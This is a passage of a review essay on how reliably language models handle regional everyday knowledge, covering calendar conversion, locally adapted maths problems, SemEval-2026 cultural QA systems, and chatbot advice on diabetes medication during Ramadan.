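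Yuan and colleagues tested seven downloadable models from the Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 families, all now old, on two tasks. The models translated sentences containing cultural terms and answered multiple-choice questions about how to translate those terms. GPT-5 nano rated the translations on a seven-point scale. Ratings for how well a translation conveyed the terms' meaning were 0.5 to 0.8 points higher when the model had answered all the questions about them correctly. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, averaged 5.11 when it had and 4.52 when it had not. Missing knowledge therefore probably contributes to poor translations, although some terms may be harder in both tasks.

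Some translations were poor even though the model had picked the right term in the multiple-choice questions. Yuan and colleagues partly closed this gap with a simple two-stage procedure designed to help models apply what they knew when translating. That fits the idea of unused knowledge, but the evidence is weaker than CAPRI's because recognizing an answer among several options is much easier than producing it, as the BLEnD results showed. A model can also guess correctly, so a right choice doesn't prove that it already knew the term.

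*CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difference in format by giving every question four options. Its standard questions asked models to match pictures of dishes or cooking steps with details such as names, ingredients and instructions. Leading models scored 94–97%. Other questions showed a Chinese dish, or pictures of someone cooking it, and asked which regional cuisine it belonged to. The eight models tested on these questions scored only 38–56%. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 96.6% on the standard questions and 48.9% on the regional ones.

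The dishes came from a Chinese recipe website, but a small test with 50 dishes from an Italian one gave a similar result. Four models recognized 92–98% of the Italian dishes and placed 56–80% in the right region.

Zeng and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowledge and its application. But the lower scores could also mean that the models know less about regional cuisines, since the questions about regions require different knowledge from the standard ones. To check this, the team removed the pictures and gave three models only the names of the dishes, without any words that revealed the region. The models' scores rose from 51–60% to 67–70%, so they knew more about regional cuisines than their answers to the picture questions suggested.

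However, the problem may be more in recognizing the dish than in applying knowledge about it. Someone can know that a ham dish comes from the province of Anhui and still not recognize it in a photograph. On average, models correctly placed 78% of dishes from Sichuan, many of which are red with chilli oil, but only 19% of the less distinctive dishes from Anhui, which is worse than guessing. Asking models to reason step by step about the pictures raised their scores by only 1 or 2 points, while adding the name of the dish raised them by 10 to 14. In CAPRI, by contrast, prompting models to consider the user's background was enough, because they had already interpreted the hints correctly.

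Even when given the dishes' names, the models put about three in ten in the wrong region. Some of these errors probably reflect missing knowledge, but the task is also hard for people. Five people who answered 100 of the picture questions averaged 61%, and their majority answer was right 69% of the time. The best models scored 56%, not far below the people's average.

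## Reliability across regions

A reliable system performs as expected under the conditions in which people use it. Reliability differs from average accuracy, because a model that answers 90% of questions correctly overall can do far worse in one country. It also differs from consistency, because a model can repeat the same error every time, for example by always saying that people in Madrid eat dinner at six.

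A reliable model performs as expected, so reliability depends partly on what users expect. Suppose a model correctly answers half of all questions about daily life in Morocco. It may be reliable enough for a user who knows this and checks the answers, but not for one who has read that the model scores 90% and assumes the figure applies to Morocco. Developers can therefore make a model more reliable by improving its answers or by telling people where its answers are poor.

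### From test scores to untested places

People all over the world use the same few language models, but researchers and developers test them mostly on questions from a small number of places. If the models know less about everyday life elsewhere and so do worse there, anyone who relies on the test scores will expect too much of them in those places.

Language models have users in many regions, and how much gaps in a model's cultural knowledge affect them depends on what they ask for. A programmer in Kano who only wants help with Python loses nothing if the model can't answer questions about Hausa food. Sahu and colleagues labelled about 24% of real prompts as cultural, which suggests that these gaps could affect many requests, though their definition of "cultural" was broad.

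Testing is broader now that benchmarks such as *Global PIQA* cover more than a hundred languages, but some regions still get little coverage. For example, the benchmark that Ousidhoum and colleagues built for SemEval-2026 Task 7 includes only two places in sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria) and one in South America (Ecuador). Developers may run regional tests that they don't publish, but users can't correct their expectations using results they never see.

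There is good evidence that models do worse outside Western countries on facts about daily life, such as what children eat as a snack. The evidence is weaker for manners, where Eriksson and colleagues found that models captured more of what is distinctive about Asian societies than about Western ones. So a score from Western countries probably overstates a model's accuracy on Ethiopian breakfasts, but this may not hold for Ethiopian etiquette.

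One of the contest's own scores raises false expectations. Jin, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *king001 at SemEval-2026 Task 7* that their system came first on short-answer questions with an official total of 78.8%. That total evidently includes the original BLEnD questions, on which the system's near-perfect scores are probably due to leaked answers. The system averaged 59.5% on the newly added places. If a company in Casablanca chose it because of the 78.8%, it would get a system that matched the reference answers for Morocco in Arabic only 32% of the time.

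### How an average hides a badly served region

An overall score can be accurate and still tell some users almost nothing. The following figures are invented:

| Region | Share of users | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% |
| B | 30% | 92% |
| C | 15% | 90% |
| D | 5% | 50% |

The average accuracy, weighted by each region's share of users, is 0.50 × 95 + 0.30 × 92 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.05 × 50, or 91.1%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen user gets a correct answer, if everyone asks equally often. It overstates the chance for a user in region D, which is 50%, by about 41 points.

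The average is also a poor guide for a developer deciding what to improve. One extra point of accuracy in region A raises the average by half a point, as much as ten extra points in region D. If half of the users in region D stop using the model, the average rises to 92.2%, even though the model's answers haven't improved. Counting each region equally would lower the average to about 82%. Developers could then see that there is a problem, but they would still need a separate score for each region to find where it is.

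### How mistakes add up over several steps

Many requests involve several choices that depend on local practice. To organize a family celebration, for example, a model has to choose a date, an hour, a menu, a gift for the grandparents and the wording of the invitation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it gets each choice right 95% of the time and that mistakes are independent. The whole plan is then right 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). At 80% per choice, the whole plan is right only 33% of the time, so a 15-point gap on each choice becomes a gap of about 45 points on the whole plan.

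Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A model that assumes the wrong country will probably get several choices wrong in the same plan, which leaves more of the other plans correct. If all the mistakes fell in the same plans, 80% of plans would be right, compared with 33% if the mistakes were independent. The actual share is probably between the two.

Users also catch mistakes, and if they correct half of them at each step, the share of correct plans rises from 33% to 59%. A lifelong resident will spot a strange dinner time at once, but someone who moved to the town last month may not. The people who depend most on a model's local knowledge are therefore the most exposed to its mistakes.

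### Dates, calendars and seasons

Questions about seasonal events are hard for language models because the right answer can depend on both the place and the year. Almost every text that gives a date for Christmas in France gives the same one. Texts about Eid al-Fitr, the festival at the end of Ramadan, give a different date for each year, so a model can't learn the date through repetition. The Islamic year is about 11 days shorter than the solar year, so Ramadan gradually moves through all the seasons. Lunar New Year can fall on any date from about 21 January to 20 February.

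Seasons and school years cause similar problems, even though their dates barely change from year to year. If someone in Santiago asks when to plant tomatoes outdoors, the right answer is around October. The usual European advice to wait until May would have them planting just before winter. The school year starts in April in Japan and in late January in Australia, so parents need new school bags at different times.

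*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tests whether language models can convert dates between the Gregorian calendar and five others: Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka, India's national calendar. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date of a festival some years later in another. The questions start from dates between 1960 and 2060. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, averaged 34.5%, even though some questions only needed a yes or no, and none scored above 80%.

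The models did worse when the starting date was in the future. This matters because people who ask about holidays are usually planning ahead. The models were also better at converting from the Gregorian calendar than to it. They are now old, and newer ones may be much better at these conversions.

Accuracy rose to 95.3% when a model could write a short program that looked dates up in a calendar tool, and this may be the more lasting result. The figure needs some caution because Miao, Fu and Wei used the same tool to produce the correct answers, so any difference between the tool's dates and the ones people follow would not show up as an error. In many countries, Ramadan starts when the authorities confirm a sighting of the new moon. A calculated date can therefore be off by a day, and families would still need the local news to know when the fast begins.

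Japan uses the Gregorian calendar alongside one that counts years from the start of each emperor's era. Official documents and driving licences carry era dates. The year 2020 was Reiwa 2, and 2019 was Heisei 31 until the end of April and Reiwa 1 after that. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, tested 11 models on this system. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and five models built for Japanese could convert years from one calendar to the other almost perfectly.

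Some models could convert a year but struggled to use it in a calculation. The researchers asked for the date ten years after a given one, always with a change of era in between. Even DeepSeek V3 struggled with the changes of 1912 and 1926. Around the change of 2019, several models gave years that never existed, such as Heisei 37. Some of these models may have learned such dates from plans Japanese officials wrote before they knew when the era would end.

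For the one model with public training text, accuracy was higher for eras that appeared more often in that text, with a correlation of 0.996. This fits the link between frequency and recall in the first section, but the comparison covered only four changes of era. Neither this study nor *SPAN* tested seasons or school years. Sasaki and colleagues suggest asking which season Ramadan falls in this year, which would combine calendar and climate.

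### Mathematics problems with local names and foods

If unfamiliar names and foods make a model worse even at tasks that require no local knowledge, regional differences could affect its reliability on much more than questions about customs. Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lost in Cultural Translation* using GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems in English. In 1,198 of the problems, they replaced the names, foods, places and other cultural details with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname, but kept the numbers and calculation steps the same.

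They then compared the scores of 14 models on the original and adapted problems. Each model tried every problem three times, and a problem counted as correct only if all three answers were right, so the score combines accuracy with consistency. Accuracy fell by between 0.3 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 5.9 points (the small Llama 3.1 8B). On the Haitian problems, most models lost 1 to 3 points.

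Such drops are small, but they matter more when a model makes few mistakes. If a model gets 95% of the original problems right, a fall of three points means 80 mistakes per thousand problems instead of 50. Several models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had statistically significant drops for most countries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Saba, which Mistral trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia, mostly did not.

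Unfamiliar culture may not have caused the whole drop. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models have probably seen the original problems in training, and any rewording could make them harder. A version that swapped the American names and foods for other American ones would have measured this effect, but the experiment didn't include one. Leaked problems can't explain everything, though, because the team reworded the problems in the same way for all six countries, and the drops were smaller for Haiti and Moldova than for the other four.

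Some of the adapted problems are also strange. One problem about two people selling boxes of chocolate bars door to door was changed so that they sell boxes of sai bhaji, a cooked dish of spinach and lentils. The question then asks how many sai bhaji are in a box, which might confuse a Pakistani child too. Karim and colleagues also report that models often miscalculated when "jija" (a sister's husband) replaced "wife", but this replacement may have changed the problem itself.

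GPT-4o picked out the details to replace. Two people checked a sample of 130 problems, and one found its choices correct in only 74% of them, the other in 79%. The team then corrected errors throughout the set, but some odd problems remained.

The breakdown of errors doesn't show what kind of mistake the local details added, because it includes mistakes on the original American problems. Across all errors, 8.5% were confusion about currencies and family relationships, and 89% were faulty reasoning and calculation.

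Karim and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a region can improve a model's mathematics, because Mistral Saba did better than some larger models on the Pakistani problems. But they note that Pakistan was one of the two countries where Mistral Saba's score dropped noticeably.

*Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) describes an experiment similar to the one in *Lost in Cultural Translation*. A language model adapted GSM8K to several cultures by changing names, currencies and units but not the numbers. This can produce absurd prices, such as 12 rupees for a lunch that originally cost 12 dollars. Three graduate students of Indian origin checked the adapted problems for inconsistencies and wrong numbers, but they were better placed to judge the Indian version than the others.

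Together, these results are moderate evidence that local details made the models of 2024 and early 2025 slightly worse at arithmetic, but weak evidence about why. The effect is far smaller than the regional gaps in models' knowledge of daily life.

### Whether users and developers can fix the problem

One objection to the whole argument is that people can adapt how they use a model to suit a region. A user can name the country or write in another language. A developer can use a local model or add retrieval, fetching documents and giving them to the model before it answers. If these measures work, a low score for the model alone is weak evidence of how well a well-designed product could perform.

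The teams in SemEval-2026 Task 7 tried all of these approaches. Jin and colleagues' king001 identifies the region a question concerns, searches documents about that region, and gives the closest passages to GPT-5.2, which writes a short answer. In K-NLPers, three models answer separately: a general one, one for the continent, and one for the country or a similar country. The models then revise their answers in response to each other, and a final stage picks one. LocuPrompt uses the model that did best for each place, has it answer in English, and translates the answer into the local language.

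The table gives scores from Ousidhoum and colleagues for these systems on short-answer questions about some of the new places, next to those of GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt.

| Place and language | GPT-4.1 alone | king001 (retrieval) | K-NLPers (regional models) | LocuPrompt (translation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0% | 56.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Bulgaria, Bulgarian | 60.2% | 57.8% | 48.4% | 34.6% |
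| Ecuador, Spanish | 53.2% | 69.8% | 51.4% | 54.6% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6% | 60.4% | 53.2% | 48.0% |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2% | 32.0% | 36.4% | 13.4% |
| Singapore, Tamil | 65.2% | 51.0% | 79.2% | 47.2% |
| Average, all new sets | 59.5% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 48.3% |

No system beat the plain baseline on average, but each beat it by a wide margin in at least one region. Because the systems use different underlying models, the table can't show exactly how much retrieval or translation contributed. Still, the results show that a fix can help in one region and make performance worse in another.

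### Naming the place and changing the language

Naming the country in a question should help when a model would otherwise assume the United States. But the BLEnD questions already name the place, and models still score low on those about Ethiopia and Morocco.

Developers can also emphasize the region in the prompt. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, compared a plain prompt with one that told the model to answer for someone living in the region. The regional prompt tended to help on multiple-choice questions. On short-answer questions, the plain prompt was often better, probably in part because the regional one led to long answers that did not match the reference. Asked for a popular snack at an amusement park in Azerbaijan, the model answered "Somsa/Samsa" with the plain prompt and wrote a full sentence about pakhlava, a sweet pastry, with the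 regional one. The snack changed as well as the length of the answer, so the way long answers are scored doesn't fully explain the difference.

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's score for reasons unrelated to culture. In *FLANS at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Bogdanova, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried three prompts with a small version of Gemma 3. The model scored 4% on Spanish short-answer questions with a minimal prompt, and 47.5% with a prompt that set strict format rules and told it to think the question through. The stricter prompt presumably added nothing to the model's knowledge of Mexico or Spain, so much of the gain must come from giving answers in a form that the scoring program accepts.

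Gao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *uir-cis-7 at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, describe a system that answers directly for well-documented regions, where they say overthinking lowers accuracy, and reasons at greater length about the others. Its multiple-choice score for Morocco was 84.0%, about the same as GPT-4.1's 84.9% with a simple prompt.

As earlier sections showed, changing the language can raise or lower a model's scores, so it's hard to know which language to choose. LocuPrompt's results suggest that translation is most useful where a model writes the local language badly. On Ireland, it scored 52.0% in English and 48.8% after translation into Irish, which still beat GPT-4.1's own Irish answers by 8 points. Translation into Arabic lowered its score by 12 points on Egypt and 11 on Morocco, and translation into Mandarin lowered its score on Taiwan from 51.2% to 29.2%. Some of the translated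 answers may have been right but worded differently from the reference answers.

Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to push a model towards a language without changing the prompt. They recorded the model's internal activity while it processed 1,000 sentences in the language, subtracted its average activity for other languages, and added the difference to its activity while it answered questions. This raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points for some places and lowered it for others. The method also can't distinguish Spain from Mexico or Ecuador, because it uses the same Spanish sentences for all three.

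### Adding documents

Retrieval sometimes makes up for missing knowledge. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that giving an older Gemini model web search improved its results for Ethiopia. In the contest, the CultRAG team found that retrieval improved its results for places such as Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes lowered them for the United Kingdom and the United States.

If a model can already answer a question about what British people eat for breakfast, retrieving five documents on the subject adds little, and one of them may lead to a wrong answer. CultRAG proposes retrieving documents only when the model has low confidence in its answer. That would help with those questions, but it would not correct wrong answers given with high confidence.

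Retrieval also depends on what people have written down. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes a system that combined keyword search with search by meaning and gave documents a 30% bonus if they mentioned the region. The system still did badly in Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese. The researchers credit retrieval with narrowing the gap between languages, but give no score for the same model without it. The bonus may favour the wrong texts. People who write for their neighbours have little reason to name their own country, so a guide for tourists could rank above a local recipe.

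Adding a small collection of documents can reduce accuracy, although the evidence from Bogdanova and colleagues is weaker than it looks. They built a collection of about 900 entries from Wikipedia and hand-written facts. Adding it to web search raised their multiple-choice score in Chinese from 83.3% to 91.7% but lowered it in Spanish from 72.2% to 61.1%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 12 Chinese questions and 18 Spanish ones, which would mean the system answered only one more question correctly in Chinese and two fewer in Spanish.

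The tie between king001, which uses retrieval and the newer GPT-5.2, and GPT-4.1 is more informative, because each set has about 500 questions. King001 scored 14 points lower than GPT-4.1 on Singapore in Tamil and 17 points higher on Ecuador in Spanish. Nobody has published GPT-5.2's score without the documents, so the Ecuador advantage could come from retrieval or from the newer model.

### Using a local model

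Local models can be very good at a narrow task that matters in their country. In Sasaki and colleagues' test, a Japanese model with 13 billion parameters got 99% of the dates that crossed from Heisei to Reiwa right. Models of similar size built mainly for English got almost none right, though they were prompted in English rather than Japanese. But a local model isn't automatically better at everything local. Choi and colleagues found that most of the 27 local models they tested missed nearly all of their own countries' customs in longer requests.

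Combining the two kinds of model might keep the strengths of each. K-NLPers beat GPT-4.1 by 14 points in Irish and in Singaporean Tamil, but in Arabic it scored 11 points lower on Egypt and 15 points lower on Saudi Arabia. On multiple-choice questions, the winning system had several copies of a model debate the answers they disagreed on. It averaged 94.8%, about two points above GPT-4.1, scoring 7 points higher on Ireland and on Morocco but 2 to 3 points lower on Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

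A developer could in principle pick the best method for each place, using retrieval for Ecuador, regional models for Singaporean Tamil and a plain prompt for Egypt. But this would require test questions from every place the product serves, and those are lacking. Ordinary users are in an even weaker position, because if they tried four methods, they couldn't tell which answer was right.

Dates are the exception, because a calendar tool works much the same way everywhere. For knowledge that no tool can calculate, the repairs have helped least where people most need them. None of the contest's ranked systems scored above 36.4% on Morocco in Arabic, or above 47.8% in English.

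## Everyday knowledge and the safety of advice

When a model gets a local custom wrong, the user may only be embarrassed, but some mistakes can get people into trouble with the law or make them ill. Offence, legal trouble and bodily harm need separate evidence, because a model that often recommends the wrong flowers doesn't necessarily give dangerous advice.

### Offence, legal trouble and bodily harm

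A visitor to Iran could cause offence by following a model's advice to accept a taxi driver's offer of a free ride. So far, the evidence for this kind of harm comes from tests, such as the role-plays about taarof, in which nobody acted on the advice. Some users have probably offended people by following such advice, but they may never find out and have little reason to report it.

At least one case of legal trouble from a model's advice has been reported in real use. *Bad travel advice from AI* (2026), a list of mishaps compiled by the betting company Bodog, includes a case in which ChatGPT answered that Chile required no visa, but Chilean officials required one. The source is weak, though the mistake is plausible. A visa rule is also closer to an encyclopedic fact than to everyday knowledge, since few residents ever need it. For laws that people might break in daily life, the evidence again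 comes from tests such as XL-SafetyBench, where models missed many of the hidden legal problems.

The same list includes the case of two hikers in Peru who paid $160 and set off for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", a nonexistent place that an AI system had recommended. A local guide warned them in time. Otherwise, they could have ended up at 4,000 metres with no oxygen supply or phone signal.

In tests, models have also given advice that could make someone ill. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Med-Diet*, found that GPT-4o sometimes suggested iodine-rich foods, such as kelp soup, to people with an overactive thyroid, which extra iodine can make worse. Ngo, Mekhail and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Support Dietetic Practice*, a review of 97 studies, raise the concern that groups with little presence in training data may get advice that damages their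 health, but they do not measure this. None of these sources documents an injury caused by a model's lack of local everyday knowledge.

### Why fasting changes a prescription

Fasting is a clear example of why a model needs everyday knowledge to give safe advice. During Ramadan, healthy adult Muslims take no food, drink or oral medicine from dawn to sunset, a period of 10 to 20 hours depending on season and location. They usually eat one meal before dawn (suhoor) and another, often large, at sunset (iftar). Islam exempts people whose health would suffer, but many of them fast anyway.

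Insulin and sulfonylureas, tablets that make the pancreas release more insulin, lower blood sugar whether or not a person has eaten. Someone with diabetes who takes a normal morning dose and then eats nothing until sunset can therefore develop hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which causes sweating, dizziness and confusion and can be life-threatening. Skipping the medicine is also risky. Blood sugar can climb after a large evening meal, and people who lack insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Going without water adds a risk of dehydration.

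The right change depends on the drug. Orabi, Elsherif and colleagues (2026), in *Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes*, report recommendations from a panel of doctors in several Arab countries. Metformin carries little risk of hypoglycaemia, so a patient who takes it three times a day can keep the same total dose but take the afternoon tablet with the evening one. A patient who takes a sulfonylurea twice a day should take less of it before dawn. For premixed insulin twice a day, the panel recommends the full dose at sunset and half the usual dose before dawn. A patient who normally injects 20 units at breakfast and 20 at dinner would start from 10 units before dawn and 20 at sunset, and a doctor would adjust this to the patient's readings. Abdelrahim, Faris and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Ramadan Diurnal Intermittent Fasting on Hypoglycemic Events*, explain that the larger dose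 goes in the evening because most people eat their largest meal then.

Patients also need to measure their blood sugar during the day and know when to break their fast. Orabi and colleagues advise doing so if blood sugar falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre or rises too high, or if the person feels unwell, whatever the reading.

A model needs information about the Ramadan fast as well as the drugs. "Three times a day with food" is sensible advice that a fasting patient cannot follow. Telling high-risk patients not to fast isn't enough either, because many will fast anyway. In *Safety of high-risk diabetic patients during Ramadan at a tertiary care hospital* (2024), 52 of 130 high-risk patients in Pakistan fasted against medical advice, and more than half of those who fasted had hypoglycaemia.

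Doctors try to identify these patients before Ramadan. The International Diabetes Federation and the Diabetes and Ramadan International Alliance (together, IDF-DAR) publish a calculator that adds up points for factors such as diabetes type, past hypoglycaemia and other illnesses. *IDF DAR Risk Calculator Update 2026* (2026) revises the 2021 version to reflect newer surveys and studies of patients who fasted.

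Specialists disagree about how much weight to give the calculator. Orabi and colleagues object that experts chose its points and cut-offs by consensus instead of deriving them from patient outcomes. In a study they cite from the United Arab Emirates, the calculator would have rated a patient who went on to have a serious complication as higher risk than one who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A Malaysian study found a figure of about 78%. The panel thinks the calculator often overestimates risk and that doctors should guide patients rather than decide for them. This disagreement matters for testing chatbots because an answer can contradict the IDF-DAR guideline and still reflect what some specialists believe.

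### Chatbots on Ramadan medication

In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice for patients*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.3), Google Gemini (Flash 3.1) and Microsoft Copilot in March 2026. They wrote 23 questions that a patient or relative might ask, covering the main types of diabetes drug and insulin. Each question gave the patient's age, type of diabetes, medicine and dose, and asked how to adjust the medicine for Ramadan. The team put every question to each chatbot in English and Arabic and repeated this two weeks later, collecting 276 responses in total.

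The researchers, all from a pharmacy department in Saudi Arabia, scored the responses against the IDF-DAR guideline. They judged 77% fully consistent with it and 12% partly consistent. The remaining 11% (30 responses) contradicted the guideline or contained harmful advice. Some responses got the dose or timing right but left out other information the patient needed, such as when to check blood sugar, how much to drink, when to break the fast, or the need for a risk check before Ramadan.

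Some of the 11% of responses may not have been dangerous, because contradicting the guideline earned the same score as giving harmful advice. Alomair and colleagues also rated safety separately, from 0 to 3. Eight of Gemini's 46 Arabic responses fell into the worst category for accuracy, but its average safety rating in Arabic was 2.98, so only one response lost a point. At least seven of the eight therefore got full marks for safety. Either the researchers considered those answers wrong but not dangerous, or they applied the two scales inconsistently. It is hard to tell which, because they do not break the 30 responses down by drug or type of mistake.

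Harmful or contradictory responses were more common in Arabic (19 of 138) than in English (11 of 138), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Gemini gave eight such responses in Arabic and two in English, and Copilot gave six and two, but ChatGPT gave fewer in Arabic (five) than in English (seven). The share of fully consistent responses was almost the same in both languages.

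The lack of consistency over time is more worrying. When the researchers repeated a question after two weeks, the accuracy score stayed the same in 67% of cases. Because most responses got the top score, about 62% would have matched by chance. A patient could therefore get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. However, some of the variation may come from the scoring, since each response was scored only once, by someone who knew which chatbot had written it.

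This experiment also can't show how many errors arose because the patient was fasting. Alomair and colleagues did not ask the same questions about an ordinary month, and the chatbots might have made just as many mistakes about diabetes drugs for patients who weren't fasting. And because every question mentioned Ramadan, the chatbots never had to infer that a patient might be fasting. A patient who asks during Ramadan how to space three daily tablets, without mentioning the fast, would be a harder test.

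The harm done by bad answers depends partly on where else patients can get advice. *Ramadan fasting practices and acute complications* (2026) reports a survey of 242 young Arab patients with diabetes. Only 55% had discussed changes to their insulin dose with a doctor before Ramadan, and only 50% had discussed when to break the fast. For the others, a chatbot that is usually right could be better than nothing, provided they don't skip an available appointment because of it.

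The limited evidence from actual use is favourable. Alanzi, Arif and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ChatGPT on Diabetes Mellitus Self-Management Among Patients in Saudi Arabia*, interviewed 25 patients who had used the now outdated ChatGPT 3.5 for a week. It suggested that one patient take brisk walks after the sunset meal instead of during the fast, which the patient found practical. All 11 themes the researchers identified were benefits. But they had given the patients sample questions to ask, and they recorded impressions rather than blood sugar, so a harmful answer could have gone unnoticed.

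### Norms that patients only hint at

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested the harder situation in which users never state the norms they live by. Their benchmark, CCBENCH-Health, which appeared in July 2026, has 60 simulated users (personas), ten each from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese culture. Each persona asks the same 52 questions, taken from health forums.

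The team started from health profiles that experts had compiled for each culture and used a language model to turn them into lists of norms and the values behind them. For each persona, the team randomly chose which values it accepted. A persona that accepts most of the values behind a norm follows it, one that rejects most of them avoids it, and one that is evenly split isn't counted for that norm. For example, the Afghan list links fasting in Ramadan only to religious adherence, so an Afghan persona that rejects that value does not fast.

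For each persona, GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 earlier conversations with a chatbot. Most of them opened with real users' messages on everyday subjects. The personas could mention eating halal food or greet the chatbot with "Namaste", but they could not name their country or religion. The model under test read these conversations and then answered a health question.

To score the answers, GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist for each persona, with one recommendation for each norm the persona follows or avoids. It then checked how many of these recommendations each answer satisfied. If a persona fasts, advice to take the medicine after the evening meal passes even if it doesn't mention Ramadan, while advice to take it at the usual times fails. The follow rate is the share of recommendations satisfied for norms a persona follows, and the avoid rate is the share for norms a persona avoids. The table gives both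 rates for GPT-5.2 with different amounts of information.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Follow rate | Avoid rate |
|---|---|---|
| The health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The question and earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The same, with an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| The question and a list of the persona's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

With the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 had a match rate of 51.7% for norms that a persona avoided and only 6.5% for norms that a persona followed. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which stays low if either rate is low. GPT-5.2 scored 0.115 out of 1, the best of the five models in that setting. The others were Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model with 90 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 397B.

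In the first row, GPT-5.2 had no information about the persona and still reached 47.3% on avoided norms, so most of its 51.7% came from giving everyone the same standard advice. Standard advice suits a persona who doesn't fast, for example, because it doesn't include a special medication schedule. The conversations helped little with either kind of norm, raising the avoid rate by about four points and the follow rate by three. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the standard advice as a Western default.

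The benchmark's scores are also less certain than they look. Two people checked 50 responses and agreed with each other 74% of the time, but GPT-5.2's judgments matched one person's 64% of the time and the other's 62%. That is a lot of disagreement for measuring a rate of 6.5%. GPT-5.2 also wrote the conversations and checklists, graded the answers and was one of the models tested, so any blind spot it has could affect every stage. Because the researchers combined values at random, some personas may hold sets of beliefs that few real people would recognize.

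Even when given a list of the persona's norms, GPT-5.2 satisfied only 22.2% of the recommendations for norms to follow. In CAPRI, by contrast, an instruction to work out the user's background fixed most of the errors about units. Models may tend not to adapt medical advice to norms, but the checklists may also be too strict. The Chinese list includes avoiding appointments on dates with a 4 in them and reluctance to donate organs, and a good answer about a rash could leave out both. Varadarajan and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping only questions relevant to over 90% of the norms, but they relied on GPT-5.2 to judge relevance.

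A more serious doubt is whether following a norm always makes for good medical advice. Adjusting medication to a fast, or leaving pork out of a meal plan, helps the patient. But the Chinese and Vietnamese lists also include stopping a prescribed medicine once symptoms fade, several lists include putting off care until an illness is severe, and the Afghan list includes leaving decisions to a husband or father. A good doctor would want to know that a patient thinks this way, and might explain why finishing the course matters, but wouldn't recommend stopping early.

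Some checklist recommendations may allow for such an answer. But Varadarajan and colleagues told the people who checked the grading to define competence as direct alignment with the persona's preferences. They report results by culture, health topic and whether a norm concerns communication or practice, but not by whether following the norm is safe. A low rate of following norms could therefore reflect both failures to adjust a fasting patient's medicine and sensible refusals to endorse stopping it.

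### Dietary advice in Turkish and English

Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues got much better results in *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (2026). In October 2026, they tested nine models on 76 invented patients, each with one to three illnesses from a list of six that included diabetes, kidney disease and coeliac disease. For each patient, every model wrote a one-day meal plan with nutritional targets and warnings, once in Turkish and once in English. The prompt stated that the patient lived in Türkiye.

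A panel of other language models graded the responses against a checklist for each patient, based on rules a dietitian had approved. The dietitian also graded 24 responses without knowing which models had written them, and agreed with the panel on 90% of the checklist items. The panel gave each Turkish response four ratings from 1 to 5, for whether the foods were available in Türkiye, whether portions came in familiar measures, whether the meals resembled Turkish ones, and whether the response offered local substitutes for Western foods. The cultural rating in the table is the average of these four. For the 12 patients who planned to fast, the panel separately rated how well the responses were adapted to Ramadan.

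| Model | Checklist covered, English | Checklist covered, Turkish | Responses with a clinical hazard, English | Responses with a clinical hazard, Turkish | Cultural rating | Ramadan rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 92% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.99 | 4.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 90% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 4.97 | 4.82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% | 87% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% | 85% | 11.8% | 22.4% | 4.92 | 4.86 |
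| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 83% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 4.91 | 4.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 86% | 14.5% | 19.7% | 4.85 | 4.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 44% | 30.3% | 52.6% | 3.50 | 2.52 |
| Cosmos-8B | 39% | 26% | 59.2% | 72.4% | 2.94 | 1.35 |
| Trendyol-LLM-7B | 27% | 26% | 60.5% | 65.8% | 2.30 | 1.15 |

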